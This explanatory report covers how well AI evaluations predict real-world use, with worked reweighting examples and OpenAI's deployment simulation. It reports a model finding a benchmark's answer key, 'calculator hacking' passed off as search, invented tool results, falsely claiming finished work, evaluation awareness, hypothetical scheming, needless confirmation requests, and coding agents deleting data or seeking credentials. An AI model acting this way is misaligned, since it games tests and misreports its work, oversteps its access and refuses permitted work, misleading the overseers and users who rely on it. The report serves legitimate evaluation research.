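# Testing AI models under the conditions in which they will be used, and who should take part in the testing

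## What a test result says about real use

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, what it tends to do, or what happens when people use it. In some evaluations, the evaluator gives the model several hundred questions and counts the correct answers. In others, the model repairs faulty software, testers try to persuade it to give dangerous help, or volunteers do a task with and without it. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks that evaluators use to compare many models. Developers run evaluations before deciding whether to release a model, companies run them before buying one, and a few governments have begun to require them.

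Most people who consult a test result want to know how the model will behave among its users. They have to infer this from the test, and the inference can be wrong even when the evaluator has counted everything correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a panel of independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice and do not reliably reveal its dangerous abilities.

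### The model and the product

Evaluators often test something slightly different from what people use. A model is a program that takes in text, images or sound and produces an output, and a product adds other software around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Companies also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. Many add scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps.

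Further training for a particular product can change a model's behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

A model's deployment context consists of its users, their tasks and languages, and the software, tools and safeguards in place when they use it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour, M the model, S the scaffold and C the context. An evaluator who tests a model with whatever S and C are convenient finds one value of that function, but reports of test results tend to present that value as a property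 of M.

### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it is a property of the conclusion more than of the test. A high score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is good evidence that a model can solve Olympiad problems. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging such conclusions, lists what else someone would have to show before concluding from that score that the model can reason, for instance that the problems cover enough of what reasoning involves.

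Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that one thing caused another within the study. Suppose half the participants in a trial get an AI assistant and the other half are supposed to work without one. If some of the second group use a chatbot on their phones, the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect of having the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the threats specific to AI, along with a model that changes during the trial.

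External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Suppose a shop wants to know how well a model will answer its customers. The test's prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty should then approximate what customers will really do, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members. The EU's Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models also requires external validity, as the Code defines it.

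Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research skill. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was probably facing a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. A score obtained this way reflects skill at finding answer keys as well as skill at research.

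Ecological validity now usually means how closely a test's conditions resemble those of real use. A list of self-contained questions has little ecological validity for a product whose users paste in half-finished documents and then dispute the reply. The term is easy to confuse with external validity, which *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes as whether the results will hold in a particular setting. Resemblance to real use is a reason to expect results to carry over, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and an artificial test can sometimes predict well.

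Psychologists have argued about the term "ecological validity" for decades. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, complain that researchers use it to dismiss one another's experiments without defining it. They recommend naming the particular context of interest instead of appealing to "the real world". That advice suits AI well, since a conversation that is realistic for a programmer may be unrealistic for a patient. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, take a similar view of automated driving. A safety record applies to the roads, weather and traffic in which the cars drove, and they treat those conditions as part of the claim.

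### Brunswik and the sampling of situations

The idea that experimenters should sample situations as well as people comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who worked on it mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) traces its history. Brunswik saw a "double standard" in his field. Psychologists worried about whether their participants represented a wider population, but they chose objects and tasks for convenience and generalised from them without justifying that step.

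Brunswik also thought that the usual laboratory controls harmed experiments. An experimenter who shows people objects of different sizes at one fixed distance has tied the size of the object to the size of its image on the retina, so nobody can tell which of the two the person is responding to. An experimenter who varies every factor independently gets combinations that never occur in life. Brunswik's alternative, representative design, was to define the set of situations to which the result should apply and then draw a sample from it. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed one student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. The study sampled 180 situations but only one person, so it supports conclusions about her perception across her ordinary surroundings and very few about other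 people's.

The method is laborious, and most psychologists did not adopt it. AI testing also has a double standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that 27.0% of them used convenience sampling (taking questions that were already available). Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling (drawing separately from each subgroup).

What a score can mean depends on the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Accuracy on the larger population is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions might have given a different result, and some pairs of models that differ clearly on the benchmark do not differ clearly on the population.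 Even this larger population consists of questions like those in the benchmark. If users ask other kinds of questions, even a sound statistical analysis will describe the wrong population.

### Five points at which the inference can break

Anyone who uses a test score to predict how a model will perform in real use assumes that the test matches real use in five ways: the cases, the system around the model, the people using it, the people judging it, and the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

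Test cases can mislead in small, unintended ways. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The exam forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles the awkward numbers in real accounts.

The software around a model can make a forecast wrong even when the test cases come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real past conversations to a new model to forecast its behaviour after release. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The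 forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the test software and the live product, and much less to the conversations used.

A test result may not hold for users whose experience or phrasing differs from that in the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from participants who know AI tools well may not transfer to people who have barely used them. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways.

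A rater is a person or a model that judges the outputs of the model being tested. Every reported failure rate depends on the rater as well as on the model being tested. Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations, and a rater catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations. The reported rate will be about 2%, twice the true rate. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check automated raters against human judgements on a representative sample. If human raters disagree, the result of that check depends on which humans are chosen.

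The last mismatch is evaluation awareness, in which a model identifies its input as a test, correctly or not. If a model behaves differently when the input looks like a test, the result describes behaviour that users may never see.

One serious mismatch between a test and real use can be enough to undermine a claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a checklist for studies of whether AI systems might escape human control, scores each study on construct, content and external validity (content validity is how fully a test covers its subject). A claim counts as speculative if any one of these is insufficient. Mismatches can also offset one another. Williams and colleagues found that errors from the software sometimes partly cancelled errors from the choice of conversations. An accurate forecast therefore does not necessarily mean that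 the test conditions were right, and the forecast for the next model may be less accurate.

### What usually happens, and the worst that could happen

Evaluators test models for two purposes that need different conditions. One is to estimate what usually happens, such as how often, in a month of ordinary use, the model will deceive a user about what it has done. The other is to find the worst that could happen, such as whether a skilled and patient person could get the model to help with a weapon. Williams and colleagues observe that developers' tests before release generally serve both purposes at once.

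An evaluator who wants to estimate how a model usually behaves needs ordinary cases in their ordinary proportions, with the product's safeguards switched on. An evaluator looking for the worst behavior needs rare or hostile cases and may switch the safeguards off. This search also requires elicitation, which means getting the model to show the full range of what it can do, for example with better prompts or tools. The two kinds of test also count successes differently. If a model succeeds at a harmful task on one attempt in ten, its average success rate is 10%, but an evaluator who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65%. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to a user who asks once and the second to an attacker who tries ten times.

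Hard test prompts are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in real use. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's sets of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, they checked whether each method had predicted a rise or a fall. The challenging prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 92% for deployment simulation. The number of cases is small, since the prompt sets cover only nine kinds of forbidden content, but the result makes sense, because the challenging prompts reflect the weaknesses of older models, and a new model may have different ones.

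Ordinary cases are an equally poor guide to the worst ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. A product that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. One remedy they suggest is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. That would help with rare failures of a familiar kind, but not where a new model has abilities that were never used in old conversations.

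Data from real use have these difficulties too. Lin and colleagues note that a company whose automated cars drive more miles will report more crashes, so a count of crashes means little without the mileage. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

The purpose of a test also limits what anyone can conclude from it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claim "the model can do this" holds even when test conditions differ from those in use, because one clear demonstration establishes it, at least for the conditions of the demonstration. The claim "the model does this 5% of the time" is less secure. In their invented example, a test finds scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own ends) in 5% of runs, below a safety limit of 10%. If the test conditions suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, well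 over the limit. Claims that a model *cannot* do something are weaker still, because they depend on how hard the evaluator tried.

### Three meanings of "representative"

A test may be called representative because its cases mirror use or because its participants mirror a population. The first is Brunswik's sense applied to AI, where prompts, documents and tasks occur in the test roughly as often as they do in real life. In the second, the participants in a trial might match a product's users in age, language and experience with AI. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) says researchers should meet both standards, because if the tasks are unusual, the result applies only to unusual tasks, even when the sample of people is well drawn.

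The word also has a political meaning, in which a representative is someone who speaks for a group. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the representatives on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel does not need to be a statistical sample of those countries' inhabitants, because its members' standing comes from their nomination. A thousand randomly chosen patients, by contrast, may tell an evaluator a great deal about how patients use a medical chatbot, but none of them has a mandate to accept a risk on behalf of the others.

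A representative evaluator helps to design, run or judge tests, and qualifies by either resembling the people a model affects or having a mandate to speak for them. If enough evaluators resemble those people and were chosen well, their responses can be used to estimate how that population would use or judge the model. A mandate justifies giving someone a say in what to test and how much harm is too much, and one delegate may be enough for that.

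## Describing the intended use and choosing test cases to match

An evaluator can match test cases to real use only after writing down what that use is. Suppose a county election office wants a chatbot on its website to answer voters' questions. The office would first describe the users and their languages (voters, some of whom read Spanish better than English), their tasks (checking a deadline, replacing a spoiled ballot), and the setting, perhaps a phone in the last week before the election. It would also list the most harmful errors, such as giving a wrong deadline, which can keep someone from voting and so matters more than a clumsy sentence. The office would then decide what to measure before collecting test questions.

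Evaluators often start from whatever data they have. Lin and colleagues call this a recurring mistake and advise choosing the claim or decision first, then working out what evidence would support it. Doing this before launch helps, because a company that never logged how often people asked each kind of question may be unable to reconstruct those frequencies later.

### Context specification

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for writing such a description. A team gathers an organisation's policies, logs and workflows, and talks to the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it. The team groups these people's concerns and turns each one into a construct, which is a defined, observable property or outcome. It then writes a "Context Brief", which links each concern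 to a construct and to possible indicators, and lists what is still unknown.

The Brief uses the example of a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees. The operator wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job, with a chatbot that lets recruiters ask about candidates. Staff wonder whether the tool will save time or create rework, and this question becomes the construct "productivity". The fear that employees will rely on the tool and lose their skills becomes "over-reliance". The Brief also describes how harm might occur. Recruiters under time pressure may accept the top-ranked names by default, and a chatbot's summary may influence how they see a candidate.

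These suspicions affect the choice of test. An evaluator can check the rankings against a file of old applications, but finding out how often recruiters overrule the ranking requires watching them work or recording their decisions. Holmes and colleagues therefore have the team mark which questions it can answer from the model's outputs and which require on-site observation.

The rail operator is fictional, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work. The process relies on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. A language model can summarise those documents, but evaluators usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff. The process also does not cover choosing test cases. To sample them, an evaluator needs to know which uses count as intended and how common each kind is.

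### The limits of use, and the mix within them

Engineers of automated cars state the limits of use as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. According to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), a car's domain includes road types, speed ranges and environmental conditions. The car should detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

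*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) applies the idea to software built on large general models. For example, a request for a cake recipe falls outside the domain of an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections, so its test set should include a few such requests to check that the assistant declines them. The election office would want its tests to include some questions about whom to vote for. Drawing the boundary is harder in language than on a road, since a user can ask about a deadline and a candidate in the same message.

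The domain determines which cases belong in the test but doesn't indicate how common they are. Software engineers call a list of uses with their probabilities an "operational profile". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a profile in its estimates, but assumes that the evaluator already knows it and treats finding it as a separate problem. The election office could count the questions it received by phone and email during the last election, though people may ask a chatbot things they would not ask an official. If a similar chatbot is already running, its records supply both the questions and their frequencies, which is the advantage of OpenAI's deployment simulation.

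Ignoring how often users bring each kind of task can bias a test result in a predictable direction. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. The spans stand for gaps in what the model knows, and a benchmark with one question per gap understates the errors that users meet. In the basic version of the theory, users meet twice the average error that the benchmark measures. Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly across the whole subject area. If people mostly ask about things the model knows well, the bias could run the other way.

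### Reweighting a test to the expected mix

If a test contains the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct the result with arithmetic. Let q be the share of expected use that falls in each context, and e the model's error rate on test items from that context. The expected error rate in use is then

E = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + …

Suppose the election office has 1,000 test questions, nearly all in English, but expects 40% of its users to write in Spanish.

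| Language | Test items | Errors | Error rate | Share of use | Weight per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 | 19 | 2% | 60% | 0.632 |
| Spanish | 50 | 6 | 12% | 40% | 8 |

The raw error rate is 25 in 1,000 questions, or 2.5%. Reweighting to the expected mix of languages gives 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% = 6%. The evaluator can get the same answer by weighting each item as shown in the last column, where the weight is the language's share of use divided by that language's share of the test.

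This correction costs precision. Four fifths of the new estimate rests on six wrong answers to 50 Spanish questions, and a seventh would raise it by 0.8 percentage points. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative. The formula in *weightflow* (2026), a guide to survey-weighting software, amounts to

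effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,579, so the test is worth about 279 equally weighted items.

Even that is generous in this case. Kish's formula assumes that the weights have no correlation with the outcome, as *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, points out. In the example the heavily weighted Spanish items are also the ones on which the model errs more often, so their results vary more. A direct calculation puts the 95% margin of error at about 3.6 points either way, which is what a simple random sample of about 163 real questions would give. With 500 questions in each language, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. A test set does not have to copy the proportions of use, as long as the evaluator knows them and has enough cases in each context. (The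 same arithmetic can adjust the verdicts of a group of raters to a wider population.)

Reweighting depends on two conditions, which *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds into its formula for deployment-weighted scores. One is that every context that occurs in use must also occur in the test. If 5% of the voters write in Vietnamese and the test has no Vietnamese questions, reweighting can't correct for the omission. Even if the error rate for everyone else is exactly 6%, the overall rate could be anything from 5.7% to 10.7%.

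The model must also perform equally well in the test and in use within each context. If bilingual staff wrote the 50 Spanish questions in textbook Spanish, but voters mix in English words and forget to name their county, the 12% is wrong for real voters, and the weight of 8 magnifies the mistake.

The future shares are often unknown. In the example, every extra ten percentage points of Spanish use add one point to the error rate, so a Spanish share of 20% to 60% gives an error rate of 4% to 8%. Reporting that range is better than picking one figure from it. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) follows this practice. It combines four benchmarks with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then repeats the calculation with equal weights and with others that favour particular tasks. It also does not treat small differences in the weighted score as decisive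 without further statistical support.

The model's own failures may also change the mix. Gans expects workers who have run into bad errors to use the tool only for tasks where they trust it. Spanish-speaking voters who get poor answers from the chatbot might go back to phoning the office, and the chatbot's average error rate would then fall even though it had not improved.

Zhang and colleagues suggest supplementing expert marking with cheap automated scores when experts are too expensive to mark enough answers in a context. An automated judge scores every Spanish answer, and experts mark a random few. The evaluator then adjusts the experts' average according to the difference between the judge's average on those few and its average on all the answers. Because the calculation uses only this difference from the judge's scores, the judge can be consistently too harsh or too lenient without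 biasing the result. They tested the method on eight benchmarks to estimate accuracy by subgroup. They also derived a version for deployment-weighted scores but did not test it. Both versions still require someone to write the Spanish questions.

### When a ready-made test stands in for the real task

Many evaluators skip these steps and use an existing benchmark, hoping that a model that does well on it will also do well in their setting. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether this holds for gender bias about occupations. The standard test they used gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measures how probable male and female words are as the next word. They compared it with three tasks closer to real use: writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, inventing a typical user for a product, and writing a short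 text for people learning English. They call tests of this more realistic kind RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

The tests used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For each realistic task and occupation, the models wrote at least 30 texts, and Lum and colleagues counted how many were about men and how many about women. They calculated three measures of bias: the distance from an even split, the overall lean towards men, and the tendency to follow stereotypes. Nine models did the realistic tasks, but only seven could take the standard test because the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not give access to next-word probabilities.

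Lum and colleagues then ranked the models from least to most biased on each test. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models are in the same order on both tests, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Across the three measures and three tasks, the correlation between the standard test and the realistic one averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Someone who used the standard test to choose among three sizes of Llama-2 would have picked the middle one. That model was the least biased in three of the nine realistic comparisons, the same number that a random choice would get on average.

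With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But anyone who uses the standard test as a stand-in does so without evidence. Reweighting the test could not have fixed this, because it contains no stories or lessons to give more weight to.

The realistic tasks were hardly better at predicting one another, with average pairwise correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. Making a test more realistic therefore may not help much if it reflects a different use from the intended one. Lum and colleagues apply this caution to their own work, noting that they wrote the prompts themselves, did not validate them against real use, and measured the texts rather than any effect on readers. They tell teachers who worry about gender balance in their materials to test for their own intended use.

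### Election answers in two languages

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran a real test like the election example, asking six chatbot models about voting in ten US states. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, published their report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, in September 2026. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, seven common to all the states and eight about local rules, and consulted current and former election officials to make sure the questions reflected what voters ask. Five more prompts per state pushed a false or misleading claim, for example about voting machines or non-citizens. Each model answered every prompt once in English and once in Spanish, giving 2,400 responses.

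An answer counted as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish, but omissions accounted for most of the gap. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and from 61% to 38% for Meta's Muse Spark.

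The gap nearly disappeared on the misleading claims, of which the models refuted 91% in English and 89% in Spanish. An evaluator who had tested both languages using only hostile prompts would have concluded that language hardly mattered. The office in the worked example would therefore need an error rate for each combination of language and task, so it would have to test more contexts with fewer questions in each.

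Wording also changed the results within a single topic. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but officials can accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 responses to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature alternative. Experts who know the rules tend to write precise questions, and a test using only those would have overstated the quality of the answers ordinary voters get.

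The 71% and 55% are not estimates for American voters in general. de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for recent rule changes and lawsuits, which make outdated answers more likely, and their percentages count every question equally, however often voters ask it. They ran each prompt only once, without follow-up questions, and used five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps. Asking the same questions in both languages was a good way to isolate the effect of language, but Spanish-speaking voters may ask different questions.

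### Models without a single intended use

The developer of a general-purpose model could object that the model has no intended use to describe, because it can both draft wedding speeches and repair tax software. Lum and colleagues call this adaptability a fundamental challenge for evaluation. Nobody can test every context, and in their study low bias in one task did not predict low bias in another.

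A developer can respond by publishing results for the uses it has tested and making no claim about the others, if the conditions of use are part of the claim, as Lin and colleagues hold. For example, it can report a model's error rate on Ohio voters' questions in Spanish without showing that the model is accurate in general. Separate results for each context are more useful here than an average, because an election office can weight them by how often each context occurs in its own use. A company that builds a product on the model has an easier task because it chooses the product's purpose, and some laws already require its tests to fit that purpose.

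A claim that covers only stated uses gives little protection if people use the product in other ways. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 models with downloadable weights a specific purpose and measured whether they accepted requests that fitted it and refused the rest. The best scored about 80% and the worst about 24%. These results are for 2025 models, but the problem is not specific to them. An automated car is supposed to stop when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, while a chatbot may keep answering. Anyone making such a claim should therefore also test requests just outside the stated uses, and check after release how much use falls there.

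A developer cannot deal with deliberate misuse by leaving it off the list of uses, because a person who wants help with a weapon will ignore the list.

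## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

The developer of a general-purpose model may not be able to list every use in advance, but it usually has a record of how people used the previous version. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its test cases from such a record.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps.

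1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic in a product such as ChatGPT. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, using software meant to resemble the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading instruction for each kind, and has another model grade the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
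5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies, which shows how good the forecast was.

In the paper's notation, X is the new model, Y is the old one and c is a category of misbehaviour. The simulated rate, r_c(X → Y), is how often c occurs when X continues conversations from Y's traffic. The method uses this to estimate the realised rate, r_c(X), which is how often c occurs once X is in use. For example, to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team ran 5.4 → 5.2, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2.

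The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4 the team registered its hypotheses and a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

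### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, given in cases per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
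|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best in the first row, where it predicted almost exactly the tripling of false reports about tools from one model to the next. In the last three rows, a developer would have made a more accurate forecast by assuming that nothing would change.

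Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat that simple assumption. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right:

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66), so the data did not support the hypothesis. Much worse scores on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed the gain on tool results.

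The simulation's forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference partly to a fixed bias in the replay, which matters most when little else changes. A developer can't use this pattern directly because it doesn't know before release which categories will change.

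The simulation's large lead over OpenAI's challenging prompts in predicting the direction of change also depends on this filter. With the filter, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the prompts in 7. Without it, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Three of the prompts' six misses in the filtered set concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the score could not change.

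The evidence on exact rates is weaker. Forecasts from the simulation were more accurate than estimates from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but with the forecasts made before release, the p-value was 0.13. After seeing the outcomes, the team had to correct two data errors, one of which had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The team does not call the result confirmatory.

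Across all 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and common misbehaviours tend to stay common. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

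Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the rate itself, because the team compares two simulated rates and any bias they share cancels out. For example, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The real rate also rose, but to 39.0.

### Why the forecast of calculator hacking failed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They found that their audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. Two models later, however, the rate estimated from replayed conversations was 21 times too low, while reusing the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

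To find the cause, the team ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own traffic (5.4 → 5.4). If that simulated rate differs from the real one, changes in what users wrote cannot be the reason, so the fault lies in the replay software. Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 does the reverse, since it keeps the software fixed and changes the conversations. The two errors multiply:

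r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from the software. With perfect software, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so a 21-fold miss requires at least an eightfold error from the software. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this.

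A developer can look for such faults before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in April, includes this check. GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates differed enough for OpenAI to call the pipeline "still experimental" and warn of sometimes significant biases.

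The dates of the conversations also matter. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, which is a reason to use the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running commands and contacting other services. OpenAI often can't restore all of those services to their earlier state, and if it let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could delete data or leak secrets.

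Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original conversation, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands in it.

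To test the realism, researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. The judge was built on GPT-5.4, and a more capable one might detect differences that it missed.

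OpenAI used the method again for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI treats these figures as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers use Codex differently.

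Like OpenAI, the bank Nubank simulates conversations before releasing new versions of its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls. Tools that change records return invented responses, so the simulation does not test the bank's own systems, their delays or any side effects. Nubank uses the simulation to reject bad versions early, but decides what to deploy based on results with real customers.

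### Whether models take the replay for a test

Conversations started by real people contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-5.2 a set of transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It classed only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

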